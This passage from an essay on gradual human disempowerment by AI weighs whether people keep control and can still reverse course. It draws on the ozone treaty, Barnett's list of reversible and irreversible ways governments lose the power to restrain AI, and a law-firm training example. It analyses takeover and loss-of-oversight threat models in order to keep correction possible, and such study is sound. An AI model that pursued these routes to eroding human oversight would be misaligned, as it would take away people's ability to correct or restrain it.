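The criticism is a strong reply to the claim that all people would lose power, but it is much less reassuring about human control. If only a few dozen people could still steer the outcome, humans would remain in control in a narrow sense, but most citizens would be no more able to change course than if machines were in charge, unless those few chose to listen to them.

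In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a sociological objection to gradual scenarios, in which every change reinforces the next and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He thinks these scenarios ignore how people respond to technology. People interpret it, organize against it and sometimes reverse its course. He even suspects that the greatest disruption could come from people's reactions to AI they expect but that doesn't exist yet.

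He is right that resistance belongs in any forecast. But protests, strikes and votes work because governments and companies need the people involved. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI erodes this need, resistance is most effective early on, when people have the least reason to resist.

### Whether people can still correct course

A sceptic can reply that nobody has ever controlled technological change as a whole. No one planned the effects of the printing press or the internet, so it makes little sense to fear losing control people never had. It is more useful to ask whether people can still change course when something goes wrong.

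History supports this view. In 1974, chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987, governments signed a treaty to phase the gases out, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. Nobody had to foresee the problem when the gases were invented. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door that people can choose not to walk through.

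This is a better standard for control of the outcome than the ability to plan everything, but it is hard to meet. The ozone layer was damaged slowly enough for a treaty to help. A few companies made most of the gases and could develop substitutes, and governments had the power to make them switch.

Suppose governments need three years to respond to a problem. A harm that doubles every three years will be twice as large by the time they act, while one that doubles every six months will be 64 times as large. AI might also help governments respond faster, though this wouldn't help with a change that nobody can undo. Forethought wants people to build AI tools for forecasting and negotiation before they urgently need them.

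Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He considers four reversible, including AI companies' political influence and countries' refusal to let inspectors in. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as society's dependence on AI. The remaining five would be almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can unlearn a more efficient way of training AI or prove that every copy of a dangerous model is gone. Barnett's employer campaigns for a ban, and others might sort the list differently, but governments can use the distinction to see which mistakes they could still undo.

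Sienicki and Sienicki apply a similar test to disempowerment, which they consider permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence. Handing many decisions to AI doesn't by itself meet that test, because people may still have the right to decide, alternatives to switch to, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

By this test, the ten law firms are in little danger when they first stop hiring trainees, because for years afterwards they can still set up a training fund and have their experienced lawyers teach the next generation. Once those lawyers have retired, the town can still start the fund, but only the AI will be left to teach the trainees, who are supposed to check its work.
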